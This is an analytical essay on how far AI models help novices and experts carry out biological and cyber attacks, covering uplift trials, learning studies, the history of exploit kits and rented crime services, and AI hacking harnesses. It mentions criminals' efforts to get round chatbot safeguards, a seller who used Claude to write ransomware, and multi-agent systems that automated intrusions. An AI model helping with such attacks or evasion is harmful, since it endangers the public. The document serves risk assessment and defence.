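In later tests, Anthropic examined whether AI lets a general biologist replace a specialist. In June 2026, to test Claude Mythos 5, it had six two-person teams devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts in the relevant fields, and the other three were general microbiologists.

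Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this to suggest the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But if specialism had no effect on scores, generalists would still take the top two of six places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much either group gained from it. The graders guessed that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

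When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the teams with a specialist did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams those were. The specialists' advantage lay in details, such as noticing that some of the proposed resistance genes would interfere with one another, which the model had not pointed out. In its wider testing, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

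The newest results concern Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that a team of experts on phages (viruses that infect bacteria) wrote the highest-rated report in a comparable exercise. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but this is only their impression.

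All these exercises are small, and Anthropic is assessing its own products. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 tests, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic relied mostly on exercises like these to judge that the model can't replace scarce specialists. A few more teams, or different graders, might change the results.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "expert". Basque's experts worked in their own field. Anthropic's virus trial used biologists without experience of biological weapons or biodefence, and many of them were probably new to the procedure they had to write. These biologists resemble the operator in the invented four-stage example who is skilled but doesn't know the field.

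The table adds a specialist to that example. The specialist matches the skilled operator at every stage except technical knowledge, where the specialist already matches the model.

| Who attempts the project | Success alone | Success with the model | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.04% | 1.08% | 27-fold | 1.04 points |
| Skilled operator new to the field | 1.96% | 35.3% | 18-fold | 33.3 points |
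| Specialist in the field | 35.3% | 35.3% | None | None |

The specialist gains nothing but was the most dangerous of the three before AI arrived, and is no less dangerous than the newcomer afterwards.

Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently concluded that the model helped most in areas the user knew little about, though one warned that people may not notice its errors outside their own subject. The typical specialist thought it saved meaningful time. Specialists could already devise largely feasible attack scenarios, so the model had less knowledge to supply.

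Experts averaged under 5 points out of 8, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain the reverse-engineering result. They mostly needed help with the unusual parts of each program, where the models were weak, and could already do what the models did well, such as recognising a standard algorithm.

Who gains more also depends on the task. Written procedures were marked on how many details they covered correctly, and models are good at gathering details from published research. Participants did not have to make the procedures work. A trial that tested whether people could diagnose a failed experiment might favour those who already knew what a successful one looked like.

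Refusals probably lowered some of the early results. RAND's teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. Anthropic gives its participants versions without the usual safeguards, so its trials come closer to measuring what the models can do.

The models have also improved, so experts who gained little from GPT-4o might gain more from its successors. The participants in Yu and colleagues' network trial, most of them experienced testers, more than doubled their average score with an agent from 2026. That agent could run commands itself, whereas Basque's participants received summaries, suggested names and answers to questions.

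### The case for watching experts first

Some people expect the first danger to come from experts, arguing that trained users can exploit each improvement in a model sooner than untrained users can. If companies wait for untrained people to succeed in a trial before acting, models may already have been helping trained people for some time.

In the invented example, the skilled newcomer reaches a 10% chance of success once the model gets the technical knowledge right about a quarter of the time. The novice's chance would be only 1.2% even if the model's technical knowledge were perfect, because planning, execution and adaptation would still hold them back.

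In Anthropic's chemistry tests, people with more scientific expertise and more skill at using the model got more out of Mythos 5, although people without that expertise also did significantly better than a comparison group with only the internet. Anthropic wrote that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to attackers who could not otherwise make such weapons. The company was less sure how much the model might speed up attackers who already had expertise.

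Anthropic's and OpenAI's danger thresholds for known weapons refer to people with basic technical backgrounds, while their thresholds that mention experts concern new weapons. Read literally, neither kind covers a model that helps only trained scientists from neighbouring fields make a known weapon. This gap may no longer matter much in practice, because both companies already apply the lower threshold to their leading models, as Anthropic did again for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

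### How many novices equal one skilled attacker?

The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous. In the example, AI adds 0.333 expected successes per skilled attempt and 0.0104 per novice attempt, a ratio of about 32 to 1. If there are more than about 32 novice attempts for every skilled one, most of the added danger comes from novices, even though each remains very unlikely to succeed.

Without AI, a skilled attempt is 49 times as likely to succeed as a novice attempt, but this falls to about 33 times when both groups use AI. Novices gain less in absolute terms but more in relative terms, so their share of all successes rises.

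Suppose a country has 200,000 people with the necessary skill and 200 million without it, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. The expected number of attempts is 0.2 by skilled people and 200 by novices. AI adds about 0.07 expected successes among the skilled and 2.1 among the novices. Skilled people would have to be about 31 times as likely as novices to attempt an attack for AI to add equally many successes in both groups.

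That conclusion depends on the project having only four stages. If it had two more stages like execution, where the skilled operator has a 0.7 chance of success and the novice 0.1, one skilled attempt would be worth about 1,570 novice attempts. The imaginary country has only 1,000 novices for each skilled person, so the skilled group would then contribute more of the added danger.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) give a general model in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* In the model, an attacker has to pass a chain of independent steps between deciding to attack and releasing a biological agent. Attackers with more power, meaning skill and resources, are more likely to pass each step, but they are rarer than weak attackers.

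Sandberg and Nelson found that when an attack requires many steps, a powerful attacker is the most likely source, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest step does the most to limit who succeeds.

The model is theoretical and contains no estimate of how many people want to carry out an attack, but it separates two effects of AI. Advice that makes a hard step somewhat easier may help most the people who can already manage the other steps. A tool or service that removes a step altogether favours the larger group of less skilled people. A chatbot that explains a laboratory procedure mostly just makes the step easier, since somebody still has to carry it out.

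### People with both skill and intent

The best-known biological and chemical attackers had scientific expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with graduate training in science. Its attempted biological attacks caused no known deaths, but its members made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, though he died before any trial.

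If the FBI was right, the anthrax attacker was a specialist who needed little technical advice. Aum's biologists had training, money and time but still failed. A model might have supplied some of what they lacked, but nobody can know whether advice alone would have been enough.

These cases show that skilled people sometimes want to kill at random, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. They also come from a period when untrained people had almost no chance of getting far, so novices who tried and gave up would have left few traces. We would expect few successful novices from that period whether or not many wanted to attack.

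### The missing laboratory trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experienced biologists to do laboratory work with or without AI. OpenAI's experiment with trained scientists had no comparison group, and the large trial at Active Site admitted only beginners. Anthropic's biologists wrote procedures, and Anthropic cautions that even experts would face a wide gap between having a perfect procedure and carrying it out. In April, it said it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge.

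Such a trial is hard to run partly because experts vary widely in skill. A scientist two years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory might both qualify, and a small study could easily put more of the stronger scientists in one group. Basque's design reduces this problem by comparing each scientist with themselves. Each would carry out two harmless procedures of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. The order, and which procedure is done with AI, would be chosen at random.

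The choice of participants would matter as much as the design. Virologists doing virology might gain almost nothing, and a company could find that reassuring. Biologists who are skilled at lab work but new to the technique would be more informative, because they have the practical skills whose absence stopped most of Active Site's beginners, but lack the knowledge that a model is best at supplying.

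## Would months of learning with AI change the results?

The beginners in the Active Site trial had 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four weeks of full-time work. Six months of full-time work on the same tasks would be more than 1,000 hours. Hong and colleagues also barred participants from studying the tasks between sessions and let those with AI use it only during study hours, restrictions that a determined attacker would not face.

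More time would almost certainly let more people succeed, with or without AI, so a short trial understates how far a patient beginner could get. The effect on uplift is less clear, because extra time could widen or close the gap between people with AI and people without it.

### How an attacker's situation differs

Participants received new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the work relied on models that existed when the trial began. An attacker working for a year could switch to a better model several times. For this reason the trial probably understates AI's effect, since models' advice has improved faster than textbooks or videos have. But it overstates the effect for anyone using an ordinary commercial product, because Active Site's models ran without the usual safety classifiers.

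The researchers paid the volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Volunteers attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but someone who badly wants the result may work harder. Attackers also select themselves, which makes them more persistent than volunteers but not necessarily more able. In the internet group, people who scored higher on non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The researchers found no sign that AI helped high scorers more than low scorers. If attackers are more capable than the volunteers and AI multiplies their chances by the same factor, the trial understates the absolute gain from AI but not the relative gain.

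Participants also worked alone. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post questions. A real group might include someone who can check the model's answers. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in which human tutors could edit an AI's answers before the pupils saw them. A trained accomplice who did the same could catch the errors that misled Active Site's beginners, in which case Active Site's trial would understate AI's effect. But the accomplice could also teach a group that had no AI, which would reduce the benefit of adding AI. Anyone planning a crime also has good reason not to ask for help, so working alone may be more realistic than it seems.

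### Will the early lead last?

The AI group made more progress on unfinished tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. If so, the AI group would complete more tasks than the other group in a longer trial. Alternatively, people without AI might catch up, having reached the same understanding more slowly through videos and failed attempts.

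Researchers can tell whether AI makes people faster or makes more of them capable by plotting the share of each group that has succeeded by each date. The table uses invented figures. In the internet group, 30% of people can eventually succeed. Each month, 10% of the capable people who haven't yet succeeded do so. In the first AI column, the same 30% can succeed, but 18% of those remaining finish each month. In the second AI column, people finish no faster than in the internet group, but AI makes 52% of them capable of succeeding.

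| Time since the start | Internet only | AI speeds people up | AI lets more people succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.7% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| 6 months | 14.1% | 20.9% | 24.4% |
| 12 months | 21.5% | 27.2% | 37.3% |
| 24 months | 27.6% | 29.7% | 47.9% |

After two months, nobody could tell whether AI was only speeding people up or letting more of them succeed. If it only speeds them up, the gap between people with and without AI grows for a while and then closes, but if it lets more people succeed, the gap keeps growing while the relative gain stays at about 1.7.

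The cell culture results do not show which pattern is closer to the truth. The AI group's average lead of six days is calculated from the area between the two groups' curves, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole period. A steady gap of 10 percentage points over 60 days would also give six days, whether AI had made people faster or helped more of them succeed. The gap was still 13.6 points when the trial ended, so the internet group had not caught up.

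Results from other tasks give reason to doubt that early progress leads to completion. In DNA assembly, the AI group lost its lead at the last step. In virus production, slightly fewer people with AI than without it reached the intermediate milestone, but more of them finished. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, and some tasks opened later than others, so the timing partly reflects those choices.

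Even if people without AI would catch up eventually, the time AI saves could matter, because real attackers run out of money or patience and a longer project gives the police more time to notice it. In the example, someone who would give up after six months has a 14% chance of finishing without AI and a 21% chance with AI that only speeds them up.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low completion rates partly to the "compressed timeframe" and suggests that the trial could still give some insight into harder tasks over longer periods. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, most of the forecasters surveyed agreed, expecting that if more novices succeeded at the core tasks in eight weeks, more would also succeed at a complete virus procedure over several months.

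The same forecasters expected only slow improvement from newer models. For a repeat of the eight-week trial, their median forecast for the AI group's completion rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, up from the actual 5.2% in 2025. They made these forecasts after learning that their first ones had been far too high, and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

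### Performing with AI and learning from it

Active Site's participants had AI until the final session, so the trial measured how well they performed with it, not how much they had learned. Only a later test without AI can distinguish the two. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may hand in good work and learn little, while one who uses it to understand the subject might write a better essay next month without it.

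An attacker often needs only to succeed with the model's help, because they have to succeed just once and can use the model throughout. In hacking, an agent can run the commands, so an operator could finish an attack without being able to repeat any of it unaided. Laboratory work requires more learning because the operator has to handle the materials. Operators in either field also need some knowledge of their own to notice when the model is wrong, or to continue if the company closes their account.

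Under good conditions, people can learn quickly from AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a class taught by experienced instructors. Over two weeks, 194 Harvard physics undergraduates studied one topic with the tutor and another in class. They learned significantly more in less time with the tutor.

According to KQED, Kestin supplied that tutor with the feedback he planned to give in class, and it encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. A beginner using a general chatbot has no expert to prepare the lesson and can ask for the answer straight away. The study also covered only two topics in two weeks, so it provides little evidence about what happens over several months.

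Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the wider research in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026). Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected met their standard for causal evidence. Students tended to learn more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Two studies of American college students found that using general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material raised scores on later tests taken without AI. Earlier studies of Turkish high-school pupils and American undergraduates had found lower scores.

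The reviewers suspect that the results differ partly because some students asked AI for explanations and others for finished work. Canadian beginners who had AI generate complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of them. American students who mostly used AI to draft essays produced better essays, but the improvement disappeared when they later wrote one without AI.

Some of the gains in the review lasted three days to a week. The studies do not yet show whether learning from AI lasts longer, which is the most important thing to know when predicting the effect of a long project. Older summaries of this research are a poor substitute for that evidence. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that an audit of 39 of them found serious flaws.

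People's performance with AI can also overstate the skill they have gained. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Those who asked for its help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. But their scores with AI consistently overestimated what they could then do alone.

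The longest record comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite competitions. One explanation is that the strongest programmers used AI alongside their own practice, while others used it as a replacement. But the study observed people's habits rather than assigning them, so AI use may not have caused the slower improvement.

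If beginners in biology behave like the weaker programmers, extra months with AI might build less skill than the number of extra hours would imply. But they can't hand everything over to the AI. A person who follows a model's instructions for cell culture still gets hundreds of hours of practice with the equipment. They are more likely to miss why a step works and how to diagnose a failure, but that gap matters less as models get better at diagnosis.

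Surgical training provides a little evidence on how well AI teaches manual skills. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Experts rated participants taught by AI slightly higher than those taught by people, but the reviewers had low certainty in this result. The AI group also reported more mental effort that didn't help them learn. The tutoring systems were built for surgical training, so these results are only a rough guide to learning manual skills from a chatbot.

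Companies' records may not show how much their users are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data from everyday AI use makes it far easier to see how people apply the abilities they have than how they acquire new ones. A company might see a user's questions grow more sophisticated over six months without knowing whether the user or the model was responsible.

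### One novice, almost a year

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is the 2026 study that comes closest to following a novice attacker over time, but its only participant was Schachner herself. She was then a computer science undergraduate with about six years' experience of running and engineering computer systems, but she had never entered a hacking competition. Over almost a year, she learned to use an AI agent for security work, practised on beginners' puzzles and then attempted five from Austria's national competition.

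For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the competition's puzzles. Only some of them had attempted each one.

| Type of puzzle | Respondents who solved it | Their average time | Schachner's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed program (beginner) | 16 of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |
| Web (easy) | 7 of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| Decoding a message (easy) | 10 of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour |
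| Cryptography (medium) | 1 of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| Reverse engineering (hard) | 2 of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours |

She solved four of the five puzzles, two of them faster than the average respondent. She was slow on the beginners' puzzle partly because the agent failed to use a standard debugging tool, so she had to do a calculation by hand. She tried more approaches than most respondents on every puzzle but usually spent less time on each, so the agent may have helped her test ideas quickly without helping her choose the right one.

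She said that by the end she could do beginners' tasks unaided but might need help with harder ones, though nobody tested this. The study also had no comparison with a similar student who spent the year learning without AI, so her progress can't be credited to the agent alone. The survey is also an imperfect baseline, because most respondents had some experience using AI in their work and they reported their own times.

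The study acknowledges that Schachner is more like a skilled newcomer to a field than a complete beginner. Her agent mostly used Claude models that were old by the time the study appeared. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available in April 2026 could solve their hacking challenges for people with no knowledge of hacking. For that kind of task, waiting for a better model may now achieve more than a year of study would.

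### What a longer trial would take

A longer trial would show which prediction is right, but its models would be out of date by the time it ended. Luca Righetti writes in his post for METR that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. He therefore proposes running trials separately from releases and using them to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide to risk.

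This approach assumes a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It can do so for a model it runs on its own computers, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded. Righetti also says the approach fails if the danger between trials is intolerably high or the next trial is too far away.

One of his suggestions, a continuous trial, might allow a long study to keep up with new models. New participants would join as each model appeared. If researchers also followed the earlier participants for longer, they could compare people who had used AI for six months with people who had just started on the latest model. They could also take AI away from some of the experienced group for a week to see what those participants had learned.

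Adding models to a trial would cost fairly little, because most of the costs are fixed once it has recruited its participants. It is harder to find people who can run a laboratory study smoothly, teach novices to use unfamiliar models and search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. Longer trials would also cost more in pay and laboratory time. If 153 people worked full-time for six months instead of 156 hours each, the trial would need nearly seven times as many participant hours.

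Trials with experts would be harder still, and Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs for them now. Teams of specialists are difficult to recruit, especially for several months, and research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. The results would also be harder to assess. Active Site's assessors could count living cells or check a DNA sequence against the correct one, but there is no correct answer to compare with a new design.

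## What did exploit kits and rented crime services change?

Someone who lacks a skill can pay a person who has it instead of spending months learning it, and cybercriminals have done this for about twenty years. Some rented exploit kits, packaged products that attack known software flaws for customers who need not understand them. The kits belong to a wider market called crime-as-a-service, in which specialists rent out parts of a criminal operation. This market is probably the nearest precedent for AI that supplies a missing skill, and researchers have measured some of its effects.

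*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how rented crime services developed. In the 1980s, a few fairly skilled people broke into networks with tools they had built themselves. During the 1990s, beginners started using tools that others had written, often with little idea how they worked. The tools were hard to operate, so people also began selling help with setting them up. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to provide the tool and the help together, as a service.

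### How an exploit kit worked

A typical victim visited an ordinary website that criminals had hacked. The site sent the victim's browser through a chain of pages to a server running the kit. The kit identified the browser and its plug-ins and chose a matching attack. If the attack worked, the victim's computer installed the malicious program that the kit's customer had selected.

Dmitry Fedotov, a Russian in his twenties who called himself Paunch, created Blackhole, which appeared in 2010. Customers paid $500 a month to use it on his server, or $700 for three months to run it on their own, according to the security company Group-IB. Those who rented the server didn't have to register web addresses or keep the attacks up to date. For another $50 a month, Fedotov rented them a service that hid their programs from antivirus software, according to Krebs on Security (2016).

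Fedotov also bought skill from others. He worked with a broker who announced a $100,000 budget for buying previously unknown flaws, and he sold a more exclusive kit, called Cool, for $10,000 a month.

The customer still had to supply victims, a malicious program and a way to make money from infected computers, but other people sold much of this too. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes services that paid website owners to send them visitors. One paid between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits and sent the visitors on to Blackhole. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed it infecting 9–14% of visitors. At those rates, visitors cost roughly half a cent to three cents per infected computer, although cheap traffic may have produced fewer infections than average.

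### What the infections were for

Grier and colleagues took about 77,000 web addresses that Google had flagged as leading to such attacks in spring 2012 to find out what kits were installing. They added a second list of known kit sites, collected more than 10,000 malicious programs and ran them on isolated computers. The programs came from at least 32 families. Blackhole ran on 29% of the final sites, and Incognito, the next most common kit, ran on 13%. Another 45% delivered a program directly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved.

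They also used internet address lookups to estimate how many visits each family's sites received. The table groups the leading families by how each made money.

| How the malicious program made money | Share of estimated visits |
|---|---|
| Installing other criminals' programs for a fee | 51% |
| Stealing passwords, bank details and other information | 21% |
| Selling fake antivirus software | 14% |
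| Redirecting the victim's web browsing | 8% |
| Showing unwanted advertisements | 2% |
| Taking part in attacks that overload websites | 2% |

Three-quarters of the lookups came from one American internet provider, so the shares may not hold elsewhere. But the first row suggests that many people who infected computers left others to profit from those machines. To empty a bank account, a thief needs a stolen password, somewhere to send the money, and a way to withdraw it without being traced.

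The measurements also help explain why customers would rent a server rather than buy the software. Half of the attack sites lasted no more than 2.5 hours, while the hacked websites that sent them visitors typically stayed in use for weeks. Someone had to keep supplying new addresses, and Blackhole's customers paid partly for this tedious work.

### Who made the money

Group-IB estimated that Fedotov had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. At full price, that income would come from only 100 server rentals, so most of the customers were probably occasional or former.

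Angler became the leading kit after Blackhole. A researcher at the security company Kaspersky, quoted in The Register (2016), traced it to the Lurk gang, which stole from Russian banks and seems to have rented out the kit as a side business. In 2015, Biasini, a researcher at Cisco, estimated that one operator accounted for about half of Angler's activity and earned more than $30 million a year from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Doubling this gives about $60 million a year for the whole kit. Both figures are extrapolated from one month of data.

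If the estimate is roughly right, one large operation earned half of the ransomware income made with the kit, even though many groups could rent it. That operation must also have had a reliable supply of victims and a way to collect tens of millions of dollars, and the kit provided neither. A lower skill requirement lets more people take part, but it doesn't follow that beginners do most of the damage.

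### Ransomware and paid denial-of-service

Other crime services left different amounts of work to the customer. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply a program that locks victims' files, and affiliates deploy it and share the ransom with the developers. Affiliates have to break into an organisation's network or buy access from someone who already has it, so they need more skill than customers of most other crime services.

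Denial-of-service sites, also called booters, require the least skill to use. They flood a chosen internet address with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that subscriptions start at a few dollars and that about $20 buys a month of unlimited use.

| Service | What the seller supplied | What the customer still supplied |
|---|---|---|
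| Exploit kit on the seller's server | Attacks, updates, hosting and web addresses | Victims, a malicious program, a way to make money |
| Pay-per-install service | All of the above, plus victims | A malicious program, a way to make money |
| Ransomware for affiliates | The ransomware | Access to a victim's network, and the attack itself |
| Denial-of-service site | The whole attack | A target and a small payment |

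Nobody seems to have tested these customers' skill directly, so researchers infer it from what the services require and who uses them. Vu and colleagues mention teenagers who disrupted online exams at their schools and players who knocked opponents out of online games. Police tend to pursue the sites' operators and leave most users alone because they believe the users are largely minors. Many operators began as customers.

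Estimates of the number of attacks vary enormously. Studies of leaked databases and test purchases attribute hundreds of thousands of attacks a year to these sites. The sites' own counters showed about 55 million a week in late 2022, but the sites may inflate these counts to attract customers. Most attacks last five to ten minutes and are too weak to take down a major website, although they can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server.

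### What happened after arrests and takedowns

In 2012, Grier and colleagues wrote that if one exploit kit disappeared, many others could take its place. This claim was tested in October 2013, when Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, Fedotov, and his team. Blackhole became outdated without him. Cisco found in mid-2014 that the number of active exploit kits had fallen by 87% since the arrest and that no clear successor had emerged.

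Large customers adapted much faster. Dell SecureWorks saw one group of spammers, who used a network of infected computers called Cutwail, switch to a rival kit soon after the arrest. Cutwail also began distributing Upatre, a tool that spread the CryptoLocker ransomware, according to The Register (2013). Cisco's count therefore measures the decline of a type of product, and some of the product's former users moved on to a crime at least as harmful.

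Biasini reported that Angler disappeared within a week of the arrests of Lurk's members in 2016. Most of the large operations that had sent victims to it moved to two other kits, Rig and Neutrino. Neutrino's rent doubled from $3,500 to $7,000 a month, according to Loeb (2016). Customers who could easily have built their own kit would have had little reason to pay that, so the price rise suggests that the skill packaged in these kits was scarce.

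Exploit kit traffic fell by about 96% between early April and late June 2016 (Paganini, 2016, *Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?*). The arrests can't explain the whole fall, because another leading kit, Nuclear, also vanished during this period. Necurs, a vast network of infected computers that Biasini linked to the same group, also went quiet but was spreading ransomware again after about three weeks.

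The evidence on sites that sell denial-of-service attacks is better because researchers can count the attacks. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied five months of internet traffic around an FBI operation against 15 of these sites in December 2018. The operation reduced attack traffic only temporarily, and one site soon reopened at a new address.

Four years later, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest sites, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues found that attacks fell by 20–40% worldwide but recovered within about six weeks. Just over half of the sites came back, typically within a day, though with 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the operation itself may have had a smaller effect. In May 2023, police seized 13 more addresses. All of those sites returned, and attacks barely changed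 in number.

Equivalent research on ransomware is scarce. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit, one of the best-known ransomware services, resurfaced a week after an international police operation against it.

Discouraging unskilled customers may be easier than cutting off their access to these services. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for the services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Many users of these sites wrongly believed that they were breaking no law, whereas a professional would already have known that the attacks were illegal.

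### Did the tools increase harm?

Krebs on Security argues that Blackhole was perhaps the most important force behind "an explosion of cyber fraud" and that it probably contributed to tens of millions of dollars in thefts. It says most customers used the kit to spread programs that stole from bank accounts. The official figure is 70 million roubles, or about $2 million, which Krebs on Security describes as the gang's earnings and SecurityWeek describes as the damage the gang caused. If it is the gang's earnings, it excludes whatever the customers stole.

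Criminals did a great deal of harm with these tools, but they might have done some of it anyway. It is hard to say how much, because online banking was growing during the same years and cryptocurrency later made ransoms easier to collect. Grier and colleagues measured how common kits were in one spring, so their study can't show whether total crime had risen.

The takedowns come closer to an experiment. The number of denial-of-service attacks fell when half the sites closed, so those sites were responsible for some of them. However, a takedown shows only what happens when some of the suppliers disappear. The sites that survived both rounds of seizures included two that together claimed more than half of all attacks. If the market had never existed, the difference would presumably have been much larger, since few teenagers could have built such a service themselves.

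Kits and services removed some obstacles but not others. A criminal with a perfect kit still needs a way to turn infected computers into money. Hughes and colleagues write that cybercrime businesses often stay small because of the dull work of administration, managing customers and cashing out. In 2017, PayPal closed accounts linked to sites selling denial-of-service attacks, which cut the sites' revenue sharply and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. The attacks still worked, but for a while the sites had more trouble getting paid.

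### A seller who relied on AI

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes how AI helped a person in Britain become a ransomware supplier. The person used Claude to develop the ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written essential parts of the program, such as the encryption and the code for avoiding detection, without Claude. The company banned the account.

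Blackhole needed an able programmer and a large budget for buying software flaws. If people with little coding skill can now make a saleable attack tool, there could be more sellers and lower prices, and arresting any one seller would matter less. But a forum listing doesn't show that anyone bought the product or that it worked well.

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that such sellers had changed the market. They searched criminal forums for discussions of AI between November 2022 and December 2025, found 97,895 threads, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later extended the study to July 2026. Coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program. Beginners got little out of them compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating. In 2026, more forum members used Claude to write software, but many who announced a finished product then complained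 that they couldn't make money from it.

Exploit kits and rented services probably explain part of this result, since a beginner who can rent an attack for $20 doesn't need a chatbot to explain how to write one. The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, and people who have found a profitable use for AI may keep it to themselves. Its findings appear to conflict with Sperisen and colleagues' results, in which agents solved hacking challenges for novices. The agents may have been capable before many criminals had learned to use them, or solving a set challenge may be a poor predictor of success in running a criminal business.

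### Packaged attack systems

The closest AI equivalents of exploit kits are harnesses built for hacking, which organise one or more AI agents to find and attack weaknesses. Most began as tools for authorised security testing. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counted 154 open-source harnesses of this kind as of 18 November 2026. Published reports linked 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups, and seven to confirmed breaches. Miessler expects the count to contain errors and omissions, and it would not include attackers who escape notice.

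One of these systems, CyberStrikeAI, automates far more of the work than Blackhole did. Researchers at the security company TrendAI examined a server that an attacker had left exposed in October 2026. The software divided the work among 44 agents, which searched for weaknesses, tested them, handled stolen data, wrote reports and produced fake login pages in Japanese. It had probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). TrendAI's researchers compared this case with two others in which people did more of the work, and concluded that attackers were still "looking for unlocked doors" but could now try thousands at once.

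ARTEX, a newer system, has spread much further. Its developer removed the code from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, after security companies linked ARTEX to intrusions by government-aligned groups. An English translation appeared there the same day. By 24 November, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet at some point since June, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

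The researchers counted internet addresses rather than attackers, so a panel that moved to a new server counts twice. Many panels also belonged to security professionals. Half were reachable for no more than about eight days, which suggests a lot of brief experimentation. The removal may not have caused the surge, since the same publicity could have prompted both. But withdrawing the code did not stop it from spreading. Most of this growth came after Hughes and colleagues had stopped collecting data, so their finding that little had changed may already be out of date.

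### Where the comparison breaks down

An exploit kit such as Blackhole did one job in a fixed way. If it had no attack for a victim's browser, the attempt failed, and the customer learned nothing about what to try next. An AI agent can read an error message and change its approach. It can also explain what it is doing, so a customer who pays attention may need less help next time.

A model can also help with several stages of a crime. Blackhole didn't write the spam that brought in victims or advise its customers on which companies to attack, but one model can do both and write the ransom note. So the lesson from exploit kits, that removing one obstacle leaves the others in place, may apply less well to AI. It should still hold for stages that depend on people and institutions, such as withdrawing stolen money or avoiding prison.

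Hosted AI models should be easier to control than exploit kits, because a company such as Anthropic can watch for misuse and close accounts, whereas Fedotov wanted his customers to succeed. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024, forum members struggled to find ways round the main chatbots' safeguards that worked for more than a week. Paid services that advertised unrestricted criminal chatbots were not an adequate substitute, and the apparent developers of one admitted that it was little more than ChatGPT without the restrictions. The researchers conclude that even imperfect safeguards add enough cost and trouble to discourage large-scale use.

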